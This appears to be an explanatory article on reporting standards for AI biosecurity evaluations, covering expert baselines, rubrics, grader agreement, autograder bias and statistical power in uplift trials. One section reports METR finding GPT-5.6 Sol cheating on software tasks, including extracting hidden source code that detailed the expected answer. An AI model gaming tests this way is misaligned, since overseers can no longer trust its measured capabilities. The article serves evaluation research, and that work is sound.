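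Claude Opus 4 matched or beat the human baseline on three of the four parts of LAB-Bench that Anthropic used, including the multiple-choice ProtocolQA, but scored far below it at interpreting figures. On OpenAI's open-answer version of ProtocolQA, every o3 and o4-mini model scored below the experts' consensus score of 54%. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but it suggests that a harder format can make a nearly saturated test useful again.

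People also disagree about what "saturated" means. Anthropic called VCT saturated in May 2025 because even an older Claude model had beaten the average expert. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, because the best model still got more than half of the questions wrong. They found it implausible that errors in the test could account for so many wrong answers.

Later results support Ho and Berg. The virology questions with images in Anthropic's September 2026 card are probably VCT, since the expert average is the same. If so, the model's score of 0.58 shows that the ceiling was well above 44%, and that the test could still separate stronger models from weaker ones more than a year after Anthropic had called it saturated. But Anthropic can no longer use it, as it had before, to show that a model is worse than the experts.

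Losing that use matters because low scores are more informative than high ones. Ho and Berg argue that a model that scores badly on these benchmarks probably adds little risk, but that a high score is hard to interpret. By mid-2025 the best model scored nearly twice as high as the average expert on VCT, yet models did not help novices in Active Site's laboratory study that year.

Sceptics explain such a gap by arguing that some laboratory skills come only from practice, and that no written question can test whether someone has steady hands or recognises a healthy culture by eye. Making a virus also requires a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to assemble unnoticed. Ho and Berg accept that existing tests hardly cover these barriers, but doubt that they are decisive. Expert virologists don't seem to rank hands-on skill far above other obstacles, and quite a few people already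 have access to suitable laboratories. On this view, high scores make it hard to rule out that amateurs can make biological weapons with a model's help, though they don't show that amateurs can. Ho and Berg therefore thought Anthropic was largely right to adopt stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4.

Better-written questions probably can't settle this dispute, because it is about what happens when people act on the answers. Ho and Berg think physical uplift studies are likely necessary, but these studies are proxies too. A study could overstate the danger by giving participants a laboratory that an attacker would struggle to obtain, or understate it by giving them only weeks for something a determined attacker could work on for years.

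## Who the experts were and how answers were graded

System cards often mention experts without making clear what they did. For example, OpenAI writes in its card for the biology model GPT-Rosalind-5.5 that it worked with "industry experts" to design and evaluate the model on a series of benchmarks. These experts could have written answer keys, graded the model's answers, or taken the tests themselves for comparison. Readers need to know which, because insufficient expertise distorts the result differently in each role.

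| Job | What the developer should disclose | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the answer key or rubric | Qualifications, affiliation, and whether anyone else checked the work | A wrong or rigid key makes the model look weaker than it is, and a lenient one rewards guesses |
| Grading the answers | Field, qualifications, affiliation, number of graders, recruitment and training | Graders from the wrong field may reward fluent answers that would fail in practice, or reject unusual ones that would work |
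| Taking the test as a human baseline | Number of people, field, degree or experience, recruitment, pay, time and tools | A weak baseline makes the model look more dangerous, and an unusually strong one makes it look safer |

Ideally, nobody does more than one of these jobs on the same test. An expert who helped write the questions already knows the answers, so including her in the human baseline would raise it. If the person who wrote the answer key also grades the answers, nobody else is there to catch errors in the key.

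Graders who work for the developer may have an interest in the result, and readers can allow for possible bias only if they know where the graders work. McCaslin and colleagues require developers to disclose the graders' institutions but let them leave out anything that would identify individuals.

### What makes a human baseline weak or strong

Suppose a model correctly answers 60% of the questions on a test about repairing bicycles. Ten mechanics take the same test for a flat fee of $20, with one minute per question and no manuals, and average 45%. The developer can truthfully report that its model beat the experts. With a whole afternoon, their usual manuals and a bonus for high scores, the same mechanics might have averaged 75%, and the developer would have reported that the same 60% score fell well short of the experts.

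McCaslin and colleagues argue that testers should work to bring out people's full ability, much as they do with models. For full credit, a card must give the time limit, the resources available, how the developer motivated participants, and how long participants actually spent on a typical question. In their invented example, the experts have up to eight hours, can use the internet but not AI, and earn $200 an hour plus a bonus that rises with their score. In a survey afterwards, 14 of the 15 rate their effort at 8 out of 10 or higher.

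McCaslin and colleagues also recommend that testers often try to match an attacker's conditions. An attacker can look things up and probably isn't in a hurry, so a baseline from experts working from memory under time pressure would tend to exaggerate what the model adds.

The word "expert" needs explaining too. Someone with a PhD in ecology is an expert in biology but may know little about growing viruses. McCaslin and colleagues therefore want the card to give each group's specific field as well as its education or professional experience.

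"Human baseline" can be just as vague. *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (2026), a study of small language models, describes its baseline well. It came from 300 senior medical students in Shandong, China, who had completed formal training in psychiatry. The researchers assigned questions at random, with six students answering each of the 1,737 questions, and call the result a "medical-student reference". Without that description, readers could easily assume that a model scoring above the baseline had outperformed practising psychiatrists.

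Recruitment can bias a baseline even if everyone in it is well qualified. *Human participants in AI research* (2023), a set of guidelines, recommends reporting where participants came from and how researchers selected them. Researchers can save money by recruiting whoever is easy to reach (a convenience sample) or by asking participants to refer others (a snowball sample), but the results then apply less well to other people. For example, virologists who all trained in one laboratory may have the same gaps in knowledge and fail the same questions.

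In McCaslin and colleagues' invented example, the developer recruits experts partly through referrals. The example is still good reporting because the developer discloses that 13 of the 15 experts work in the United States and that few have direct experience of weapons development. A random sample is probably unrealistic because few people have the relevant expertise.

A baseline can also be too strong for its purpose. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, compares the systems with 24 researchers who had direct experience of their task's subject. They had recently worked at organisations such as Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field before starting. At least two people attempted each task, with the same time and computing budgets as the AI systems, and the best attempt became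 the baseline.

Taking the best expert attempt at each task makes the baseline considerably harder to match. If two experts each succeed on half the tasks, and their successes are independent, at least one of them succeeds on 75%. A model that succeeds on 60% would beat either expert alone but fall short of the baseline. This baseline is reasonable for testing whether AI can match the best human work. But it is too high for a developer to use to argue that its model lacks a dangerous capability, since an attacker might need only one ordinary expert's help.

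OpenAI's baseline of 54% on its open-answer version of ProtocolQA is a consensus score, and a typical scientist working alone would probably have scored lower. Developers should state whether a baseline is an average, a consensus or a best attempt. They should also state how many people took part, because a baseline from only a few people is a noisy estimate.

Information hazards are rarely a good reason to leave these details out. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, which draws on discussions among the AI companies in the Forum, places participants' expertise and human baseline scores in the tier for public disclosure. However, it notes that some groups may want to describe participants only in general terms, depending on the results.

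### Gemini 2.5 Pro without and with expert scores

Google DeepMind's system card for Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores on six chemical and biological tests only with those of other Gemini models. Readers could see that the new model did somewhat better than its predecessors on every test, but not whether any score was high enough to worry about.

Reed and colleagues added expert scores from earlier publications to Google's chart. Gemini 2.5 Pro then appeared ahead of the experts on three of the tests, and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. Google's scores hadn't changed, but with the expert scores for comparison, the model seemed to perform at roughly expert level or above across the whole set.

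McCaslin and colleagues warn that comparing models only with other models can have a "ratcheting" effect. Suppose experts score 50% on a test, a developer's first model scores 30%, and each new model scores five points more than the last. The sixth model after the first scores 60%, ten points above the experts, yet none of the developer's cards reported more than a five-point improvement.

The auditors point out in their chart's caption that it compares Gemini's score on the easier single-answer version of the Virology Capabilities Test with the experts' score on the harder multiple-select version, which exaggerates the model's advantage. OpenAI's human baseline for the single-answer version would probably have been a fairer comparison. The mismatch affects only one of the six comparisons, so Google's readers would still have learned a lot from the expert scores.

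A human baseline is sometimes impractical. It may cost too much, raise legal problems, or add little because models are already far ahead of experts. In those cases, McCaslin and colleagues accept other reference points, such as a panel of specialists who agree over several rounds on which scores would be concerning. This is less direct than testing people, and specialists can misjudge how hard a test is.

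### Rubrics and critical errors

SecureBio tests OpenAI's models with multiple-choice questions, which a computer can mark, and open-ended questions, which someone has to judge. It scores the open-ended answers against a rubric.

Small choices in a rubric can change the score a great deal. Suppose a model writes ten steps for making yoghurt. Nine are correct, but the other adds the live culture to nearly boiling milk, which would kill the culture. The answer scores 90% if the rubric awards one point per correct step, but zero if the rubric fails any answer with a critical error, meaning a mistake that could ruin the result.

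The better choice depends on the threat model. A beginner following the recipe would end up with warm milk and might never find out why, so 90% would exaggerate how much the model helped. An experienced cheesemaker would spot the mistake immediately and might find the other nine steps useful, so zero would understate the help. Under McCaslin and colleagues' example rubric, a step earns no point if it contains a critical error or lacks the detail needed to carry it out, but the other steps still count. A developer using this kind of rubric to assess the risk from novices should also report how many answers had no critical errors.

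A rubric that only checks whether each step is present can miss mistakes in their order, so a recipe that adds the culture before boiling the milk could get full marks. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, a RAND report on scoring laboratory protocols automatically, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they still need to address the challenges of step order and clarity in rubric design. Rubrics can also be too strict. McCaslin and colleagues mention criteria that reject answers in alternative units, which would be like failing the yoghurt recipe for giving its temperatures in Fahrenheit.

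Readers also need to know how graders applied the rubric. At a minimum, McCaslin and colleagues want developers to describe the grading instructions and state whether grading was blind, so that graders didn't know whether a person or a model had written each answer. Graders who know an answer came from a model might read it more suspiciously if they expect models to make things up, or less suspiciously if they are impressed by AI. Either attitude would distort a comparison with a human baseline.

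For full credit, the developer must report how many people graded each answer independently and how it settled disagreements. In McCaslin and colleagues' example, three graders see the answers in random order and spend about eight minutes on each question. They disagree on 23% of the questions, discuss those for 15 minutes each, and exclude the 7% they still can't agree on.

When graders disagree, a majority vote can override the one grader who noticed a real problem, and letting a senior expert decide gives that person a lot of influence. Excluding disputed answers can remove the most difficult or original ones.

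### How much graders agree

Readers can put more trust in a score if different graders would have given similar marks. The simplest measure is the share of answers on which two graders agree, but this can be misleading because graders will agree on some answers by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. Chance agreement is what we would expect if each grader kept the same overall pass rate but assigned passes and fails at random.

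Suppose two graders, Ana and Ben, each mark the same 100 yoghurt recipes as pass or fail. Both pass 40 recipes and both fail another 40. Of the remaining 20, each grader passes ten that the other fails.

- They agree on 80 of the 100 recipes, so observed agreement is 0.80.
- Each passes 50 recipes. By chance, both would pass a recipe with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and both would fail it with the same probability, so chance agreement is 0.50.
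- Kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6.

Now suppose that both pass 90 recipes and split evenly on the other ten, so that each alone passes five.

- They agree on 90 recipes, so observed agreement is 0.90.
- Each passes 95 recipes. Chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905.
- Kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05.

Raw agreement rose from 80% to 90%, yet kappa fell from 0.6 to slightly below zero because Ana and Ben each failed five recipes but never the same one. Their marks therefore give no sign that they agree on what makes a recipe bad. A developer that reported only "90% agreement" would hide this.

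However, kappa can be low even when the graders are competent. When nearly every answer passes, there are very few failures for them to agree on, and changing a few marks would change kappa a lot. The most informative report would give the full counts, which are only four numbers for two graders marking pass or fail.

The counts also let readers see how much the score depends on the rule for settling disagreements:

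| Rule for the split answers | Score with 40 both pass, 40 both fail, 20 split | Score with 90 both pass, 10 split |
|---|---|---|
| Pass only if both graders pass the answer | 40% | 90% |
| Average the two graders' scores | 50% | 95% |
| Pass if either grader passes the answer | 60% | 100% |
| Exclude the answer | 50% | 100% |

McCaslin and colleagues also accept suitable statistics other than kappa, such as Krippendorff's alpha, which works with more than two graders, and Spearman's correlation, which measures how similarly two graders rank the answers. A bare statement that agreement was high meets the minimum, but it can mean very little, as Ana and Ben's marks illustrate.

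### Checking an autograder against people

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so developers often use a language model as the grader. McCaslin and colleagues want the card to name this autograder, describe any changes the developer made to it, and outline its instructions. For full credit, the card must also include an example prompt, redacted if necessary, and explain whether the developer combined several gradings of the same answer. Taking the median of five gradings, for instance, reduces the effect of an occasional unusual grade.

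*Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND report by Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), compared five ways of setting up an autograder on four sets of expert-graded answers, including two in biology. The best method gave the model a single rubric. It reduced the average gap between the autograder's scores and the experts' by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with the baseline autograders. More elaborate methods, such as breaking the rubric into many smaller criteria or having software optimise the instructions, did worse. A single rubric is also fairly easy for a developer to describe or publish.

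The best autograder also matched or outperformed non-expert human graders, at less than a thousandth of the cost. But the human comparison was a small pilot, and matching non-experts isn't enough for a test whose answers only a virologist can judge. Dev and colleagues encourage benchmark developers to check their autograders against experts in the field before using them.

*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) covers two computer-science exams and reports that newer models, such as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, could match human graders without special tuning. However, the models ranked differently on the two exams, so a developer can't justify its autograder by citing the same model's good results on a different test. In 2025, Persaud and colleagues concluded that their autograder for laboratory protocols needed more rigorous study before anyone could be sure of its accuracy.

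To get full credit for validation, a developer must report a measure of the autograder's agreement with human graders or another autograder, and state whether the comparison covered all the answers or a sample. In McCaslin and colleagues' example, three microbiologists grade 192 of 1,920 answers, and their grades have an average Spearman correlation of about 0.8 with the autograder's. Spearman's correlation depends only on the order of the answers, so an autograder that gave every answer ten points too many could still correlate perfectly with the experts. If the developer compares the score with a fixed threshold, it should also report how far the autograder's average score was from the experts' average.

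Developers should also keep the answers they use to improve an autograder separate from those they use to check it. For *HelpBench* (2026), a benchmark on privacy, safety and security advice, researchers had the grading model explain why it marked each criterion as met or unmet, then revised the criteria descriptions until the correlation with human scores stopped improving. This is a sensible way to find unclear wording, but agreement measured on the answers that guided the revisions will usually be higher than agreement on new ones. A system card should therefore state which kind it reports.

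### Autograders that favour their own family

Developers can easily use their own models as autograders, but a model may score answers from itself or others in its family too highly. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges tended to give higher scores to other models in their own family, even after accounting for answer quality, while Llama and Mistral judges did not.

The problem persists in current models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written each one. For each answer, the researchers compared the rank given by the model that wrote it with the average rank from the other seven. Because all eight models ranked the same answer, its quality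 couldn't explain the difference.

All eight models favoured their own answers, placing them 1.22 positions higher on average than the other judges did. The bias remained when the researchers removed the rubric, and it shrank by about 0.09 positions when they revealed who had written each answer. Hiding the author's name is therefore not enough to make an autograder impartial. The bias may arise because a model that makes a factual error in an answer will also accept that error when grading.

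Results from rankings may overstate self-preference bias in system cards, which more often use rubrics. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found a much smaller bias when judges assessed answers against separate criteria than when they chose between two answers. The bias persisted even with criteria that a computer can check, such as whether a text contains no commas. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if they had written it themselves.

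For example, GPT-5 judged 97% of the criteria correctly on a coding benchmark, the best result of the 12 judges, but it was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failures as those of unrelated models. An autograder with high overall accuracy can therefore still be biased towards its own answers, so developers should report its agreement with experts separately for the model they are testing. The bias isn't universal, though. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, Llama 4 Maverick was less likely to overrate its own answers than those of unrelated models.

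HealthBench's criteria are more subjective, and Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference could shift scores on it by up to 10 points. GPT-5 scored itself about four points too high compared with a panel of judges. An error of that size matters when a score is close to a threshold, as GPT-Rosalind-6's 78.3% is to OpenAI's 80% mark. Criteria that penalise faults were more prone to the bias than those that reward good features, which is a concern for any rubric that deducts points for critical errors.

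None of these three studies examined dangerous-capability evaluations, so the size of the bias there is uncertain. Its likely direction depends on what the test measures. A generous autograder makes the developer's model look more dangerous in a test of dangerous knowledge, which at least errs on the side of caution, but safer in a test of whether the model handles harmful requests properly.

Pombal and colleagues report that a panel of judge models from different companies reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it. Developers may also be reluctant to send hazardous questions to a competitor's model, and that model might refuse to grade the answers. Having experts grade a sample avoids both problems but gives up some of the savings from using an autograder.

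### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

Even a perfectly consistent grader needs a rule for answers that satisfy a task's literal wording but not its purpose. METR (2026) ran into this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR reports a "50% time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

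METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same setup. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The result depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts:

- Counting them as failures, which is METR's standard method, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours.
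- Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.
- Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

The choice determines whether GPT-5.6 Sol looks less capable than Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview or far more capable. The Decoder notes that Mythos Preview had earlier reached at least 16 hours. Measurements in this range are uncertain because only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more.

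All three rules have problems. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for software work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which helps explain the very wide confidence interval. METR adds that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

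METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI. It also concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. If METR had published only the 11.3 hours from its standard method, the figure would have looked precise, and readers would not have known that treating cheating differently could multiply it more than twentyfold.

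## Whether the study could detect the effect

A study with good questions and fair graders can still be too small to detect the effect it was designed to measure. This is a particular problem in dangerous-capability evaluations because readers tend to take "we found no significant uplift" as good news, and a small study is likely to produce that result even if the model is dangerous.

### Power, false negatives and intervals

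In the earlier example, sixty students growing baker's yeast are split evenly between the two groups. Suppose 20% succeed with the internet alone, and the model doubles this to 40%. A standard test has only about a 40% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, meaning one so large that chance would produce it less than 5% of the time if the model had no effect. The 40% chance of detecting the effect is the study's statistical power. The other 60% of the time, the study gives a false negative, and the developer can truthfully report "no significant uplift" for a model that doubles novices' success rate.

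A study's smallest detectable effect is the smallest effect it would find with a given probability, called its power, which researchers usually set at 80%. With 30 students per group, the model would have to raise success from 20% to about 54% for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, so a null result would not be very reassuring.

A confidence interval gives similar information after the study. Suppose six of the 30 students with only the internet succeed, and nine of the 30 with the model. The difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −12 to +32. (If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true difference.) The interval includes zero, so a report could accurately say "no significant uplift", but it could just as accurately say that the model might raise the success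 rate by 32 points.

In most research, a weak study mainly hurts the people who run it. A drug company that wants to show that its drug works has a reason to recruit enough patients, because a small trial will probably fail to show it. A developer testing for dangerous capabilities usually hopes to find nothing, so even an honest developer may run too small a study, which is cheaper and more likely to find nothing.

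Medical researchers face a similar problem when they want to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one. They decide in advance how much worse would be acceptable, then must show that the confidence interval excludes any larger difference. An AI developer could do the same by naming the largest uplift it would accept and showing that the upper end of its confidence interval is below that limit.

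### A benchmark with 33 questions

For a benchmark, the 95% margin of error is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the score and n is the number of questions. With 33 questions and a score of 50%, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 33), or about 17 percentage points either way. Getting it down to 5 points takes about 385 questions. Because of the square root, halving the margin requires four times as many questions.

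Anthropic's private test of bioweapons knowledge has 33 questions, and Claude Opus 4 beat the experts on 17 of them. That is 52%, with an interval from about 34% to 69%. Anthropic's threshold was 27 questions, or 82%, so the test was large enough to distinguish the model's performance from the threshold. If the model had won on 24 questions, the interval would have run from 58% to 88%. That range includes the threshold, so the test could not have ruled out that the model had reached it.

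The formula accounts only for chance in which questions are on the test. Anthropic also considered this test highly variable because people graded it by hand, so the real uncertainty is larger. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had scored 18, and a difference of one question is too small to be meaningful.

### Why repeating the test doesn't fix this

Models often give different answers to the same question, so developers may run a test several times and average the scores. Averaging reduces the uncertainty from the model's inconsistency but not the uncertainty from having few questions.

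Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each of the easier half of the questions correctly and a 10% chance on each of the harder half. Its average is 50%. The variance of a single answer, 0.25, then splits into 0.16 from differences between questions and 0.09 from inconsistency on the same question. Repeating the test k times divides only the 0.09 by k. With 33 questions, the margins are:

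| Runs per question | Margin for the score on these 33 questions | Margin for the score on all similar questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±10.2 points | ±17.1 points |
| 10 | ±3.2 points | ±14.0 points |
| 100 | ±1.0 point | ±13.7 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±13.6 points |

A developer that ran this test 100 times could report "50%, plus or minus 1 point". This would be true of the 33 questions in the test, but an attacker will ask different ones. The last column is the relevant one for judging danger, and it hardly improves after the first ten runs.

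Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) formalize this distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which NIST published in February as NIST AI 800-3. They call performance on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on all potential questions of the same kind "generalized accuracy". NIST notes in its announcement, *New Report*, that evaluators often give one number without making clear which of the two they mean. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The simple formula above is valid for generalized accuracy but gives needlessly wide intervals for benchmark accuracy.

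Keller and colleagues also tried the generalized linear mixed model, which is common in other fields but rare in AI testing. It estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability at the same time. They applied it to 22 models on three public benchmarks and got narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than with simple averages. The method requires evaluators to make more assumptions about the data, but it gives them some ways to check these.

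The method can also show whether extra runs or new questions would help more. The models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about simple tables of data and one about whether arguments are logically valid. On the logic problems, more of the variation came from models answering the same question inconsistently, so extra runs would help more there. On the table problems, more of it came from differences between questions, so writing new questions would help more.

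None of the three benchmarks tests dangerous capabilities, and no statistical method can show how a model would perform on kinds of questions that the developer never asked. If one firm writes all 33 questions with the same few obstacles in mind, even a perfect estimate of generalized accuracy covers only those obstacles.

Repeated runs can also show how much a persistent user might get out of a model. On the "creative biology" questions, Claude Opus 4 averaged 0.45, but it scored 0.81 when Anthropic took the best of 30 attempts at each question. Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker could not tell which of the 30 answers was right. That seems reasonable for these questions, but less so for a task where the attacker can test the answers.

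### The largest laboratory trial

Effects are harder to detect in uplift studies than in question-based tests because people vary more than test questions do. The best example is Active Site's laboratory study, which ran from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest and longest study of its kind.

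The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. The 76 people in one group could use the internet, and the 77 in the other could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The main outcome was whether someone completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

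Four people with a model (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) managed this. With only nine successes in total, the study was unlikely to detect an effect unless it was very large, so we can't conclude from these rates that the models didn't help.

Hong and colleagues had planned for many more successes than they saw. Using pilot simulations, they assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish, and calculated that about 75 people per group would give 90% power to detect that difference. The experts and skilled forecasters they surveyed also overestimated how novices would do, predicting 12% and 27% for the two groups.

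The low completion rate greatly reduced the study's statistical power. Hong and colleagues estimate that, given the internet group's actual results, the study had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Since the internet group's success rate was 6.6%, those correspond to success rates of about 12% and 17% in the model group. With about 76 people per group, the study would have had 80% power only if the model had raised the success rate to roughly 22% under the usual two-sided test, or about 20% under the one-sided test Hong and colleagues used, which only looks for improvement. Detecting a doubling of the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, with 80% power would have taken about 320 people per group under a two-sided test.

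The confidence interval is more informative than the statement that there was no significant difference. People with a model were 0.79 times as likely to finish, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So the models might have cut the success rate from 6.6% to about a quarter of that, or raised it to about 17%.

Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimate that access to the language models made success on a "typical" task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The earlier interval also ends at 2.62, by coincidence.) A 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the statistical model and its starting assumptions are right. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

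This analysis makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models more than roughly tripled novices' success rate on this kind of task. It can't rule out that they lowered the rate, left it unchanged, or doubled it. Whether a doubling would be tolerable depends on how many people would try to make a weapon and how many already succeed, which no laboratory trial can measure. Hong and colleagues also did this pooled analysis after the fact, so it deserves less weight than the one they registered in advance.

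Other results suggest the models did help somewhat. The model group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps and finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner. On that task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed significance (P = 0.059). The difference was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, but leaving people out after randomisation can make the two groups less comparable. Hong and colleagues rightly treated this as a supporting analysis and counted the other 25 participants as failures in the main analysis.

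These results are specific to the models, users and conditions of that summer. Participants had four hours of training in using language models and a fully equipped laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

Models had a much clearer effect in a written study from the same month. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI and SecureBio, reports that access to models raised novices' accuracy on biology questions from about 5% to over 17%. The paper gives this as 4.16 times (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The 4.16 is probably an odds ratio, since 17% is only about 3.4 times 5%. A system card should always state which kind of ratio it uses.

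*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on both studies, concludes that the intellectual obstacles to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. The studies' intervals overlap little, even allowing for their different kinds of ratio, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the gap between their results. But the laboratory trial is consistent with a physical effect of up to about 2.6 times, so the physical obstacles may be falling as well.

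### Pilots with eight and ten people

Much smaller trials can still be useful if their authors are open about the size. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot from December 2025 with ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five had OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. Each tried to put a gene into harmless bacteria and get them to produce a protein.

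On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five in the internet group. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. A developer could therefore report that o1 tripled the success rate or raised it by a third, depending on which count it chose. Neither difference is close to statistically significant. With one first-attempt success in the internet group, all five people with o1 would have had to succeed on that attempt for the difference to reach the usual threshold for significance.

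Romero-Severson and colleagues state that their study did not have enough statistical power. They also argue that formal hypothesis tests make no sense for uplift studies, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation. They would rather record in detail where people get stuck and how they use the model. Such observations can explain how a model helps. For example, they noticed that the instructions from an earlier version of the set-up repeatedly included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. But observations can't put an upper limit on the effect, which a release decision requires, and large differences between people are a reason to recruit more participants.

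The difficulty of the task matters as much as the number of people. In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot with eight people and saw no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those without a model. If nearly everyone succeeds anyway, a model can't raise the success rate much. Hong and colleagues had the opposite problem, because their task was so hard that almost everyone failed. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) acknowledges that the company's pilot was not strong evidence either way, which is a good way to report a null result from eight people.

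### Anthropic's planning trial

The Claude Opus 4 card describes a trial that did inform a release decision. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric.

The internet group averaged 25% ± 13%, the Opus 4 group 63% ± 13%, and a group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 42% ± 11%. Anthropic reports an uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4. It had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk.

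Anthropic gives no interval for either ratio and doesn't define "±" in the text. The symbol could stand for the spread of individual scores (the standard deviation), the margin of a 95% confidence interval, or the standard error, which is about half that margin. Assuming nine people per group, a standard approximation gives these 95% intervals:

| If "±" means | Uplift from Opus 4 | Uplift from Sonnet 4 |
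|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1.7 to 3.6 | 1.1 to 2.5 |
| 95% margin | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Standard error | 0.8 to 7.5 | 0.5 to 5.3 |

For Opus 4, the upper end is above 2.8 on every reading. Anthropic judged 2.53 too close to the threshold to rule out the danger and applied its stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3. Developers should treat a small study this way when its result falls just below the threshold.

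Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 did not need the stricter safeguards. The trial supports that conclusion if "±" is a standard deviation, but not on the other two readings. Anthropic had other evidence, including red-teaming by Deloitte, so the decision may well have been right. But readers would have known how much the trial contributed to it if the card had included one more sentence explaining "±".

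The trial also could not have produced the result that Anthropic considered most alarming. With the internet group at 25%, a perfect score in the model group would have been only a fourfold uplift. Anthropic mentions an alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, but if this means a rise of 80 percentage points, the trial could not have met it either. Before a trial, a developer should check that its thresholds are attainable at the expected baseline.

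### What a system card should publish

A reader needs six facts to judge whether an uplift study could have found the effect. Hong and colleagues report all of them, and they fit in a small table:

| What to publish | Why it matters | Hong and colleagues' trial |
|---|---|---|
| Planned effect size | Shows what the study was built to find | A rise of 21.6 points, with 90% power |
| Assumed baseline | Readers can compare it with what happened | 18.8% assumed, 6.6% observed |
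| Sample size per group | Determines most of the uncertainty | 77 with models, 76 without |
| Stopping rule | Prevents a developer from stopping when the result suits it | Fixed at 39 sessions over eight weeks |
| Dropouts, and how the analysis treats them | Uneven losses can create or hide an effect | 13 with models and 12 without left early or missed too many sessions, and counted as failures |
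| Upper bound on the effect | Shows how much uplift the data allow | 2.62 times as likely to finish |

The upper bound matters most for a release decision, and readers can compare it with a threshold, ideally one that the developer fixed before the trial. Developers should also publish the raw counts, so that others can combine several small studies that each prove little into a useful estimate. None of these six facts would help anyone make a weapon.

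There is still little guidance on reporting uplift studies, and McCaslin and colleagues leave such studies out of STREAM's scoring. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) go further in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, which gives 33 guidelines on planning and reporting trials. They ask researchers to report effect sizes with confidence intervals and to match the strength of causal claims to how far others can verify them.

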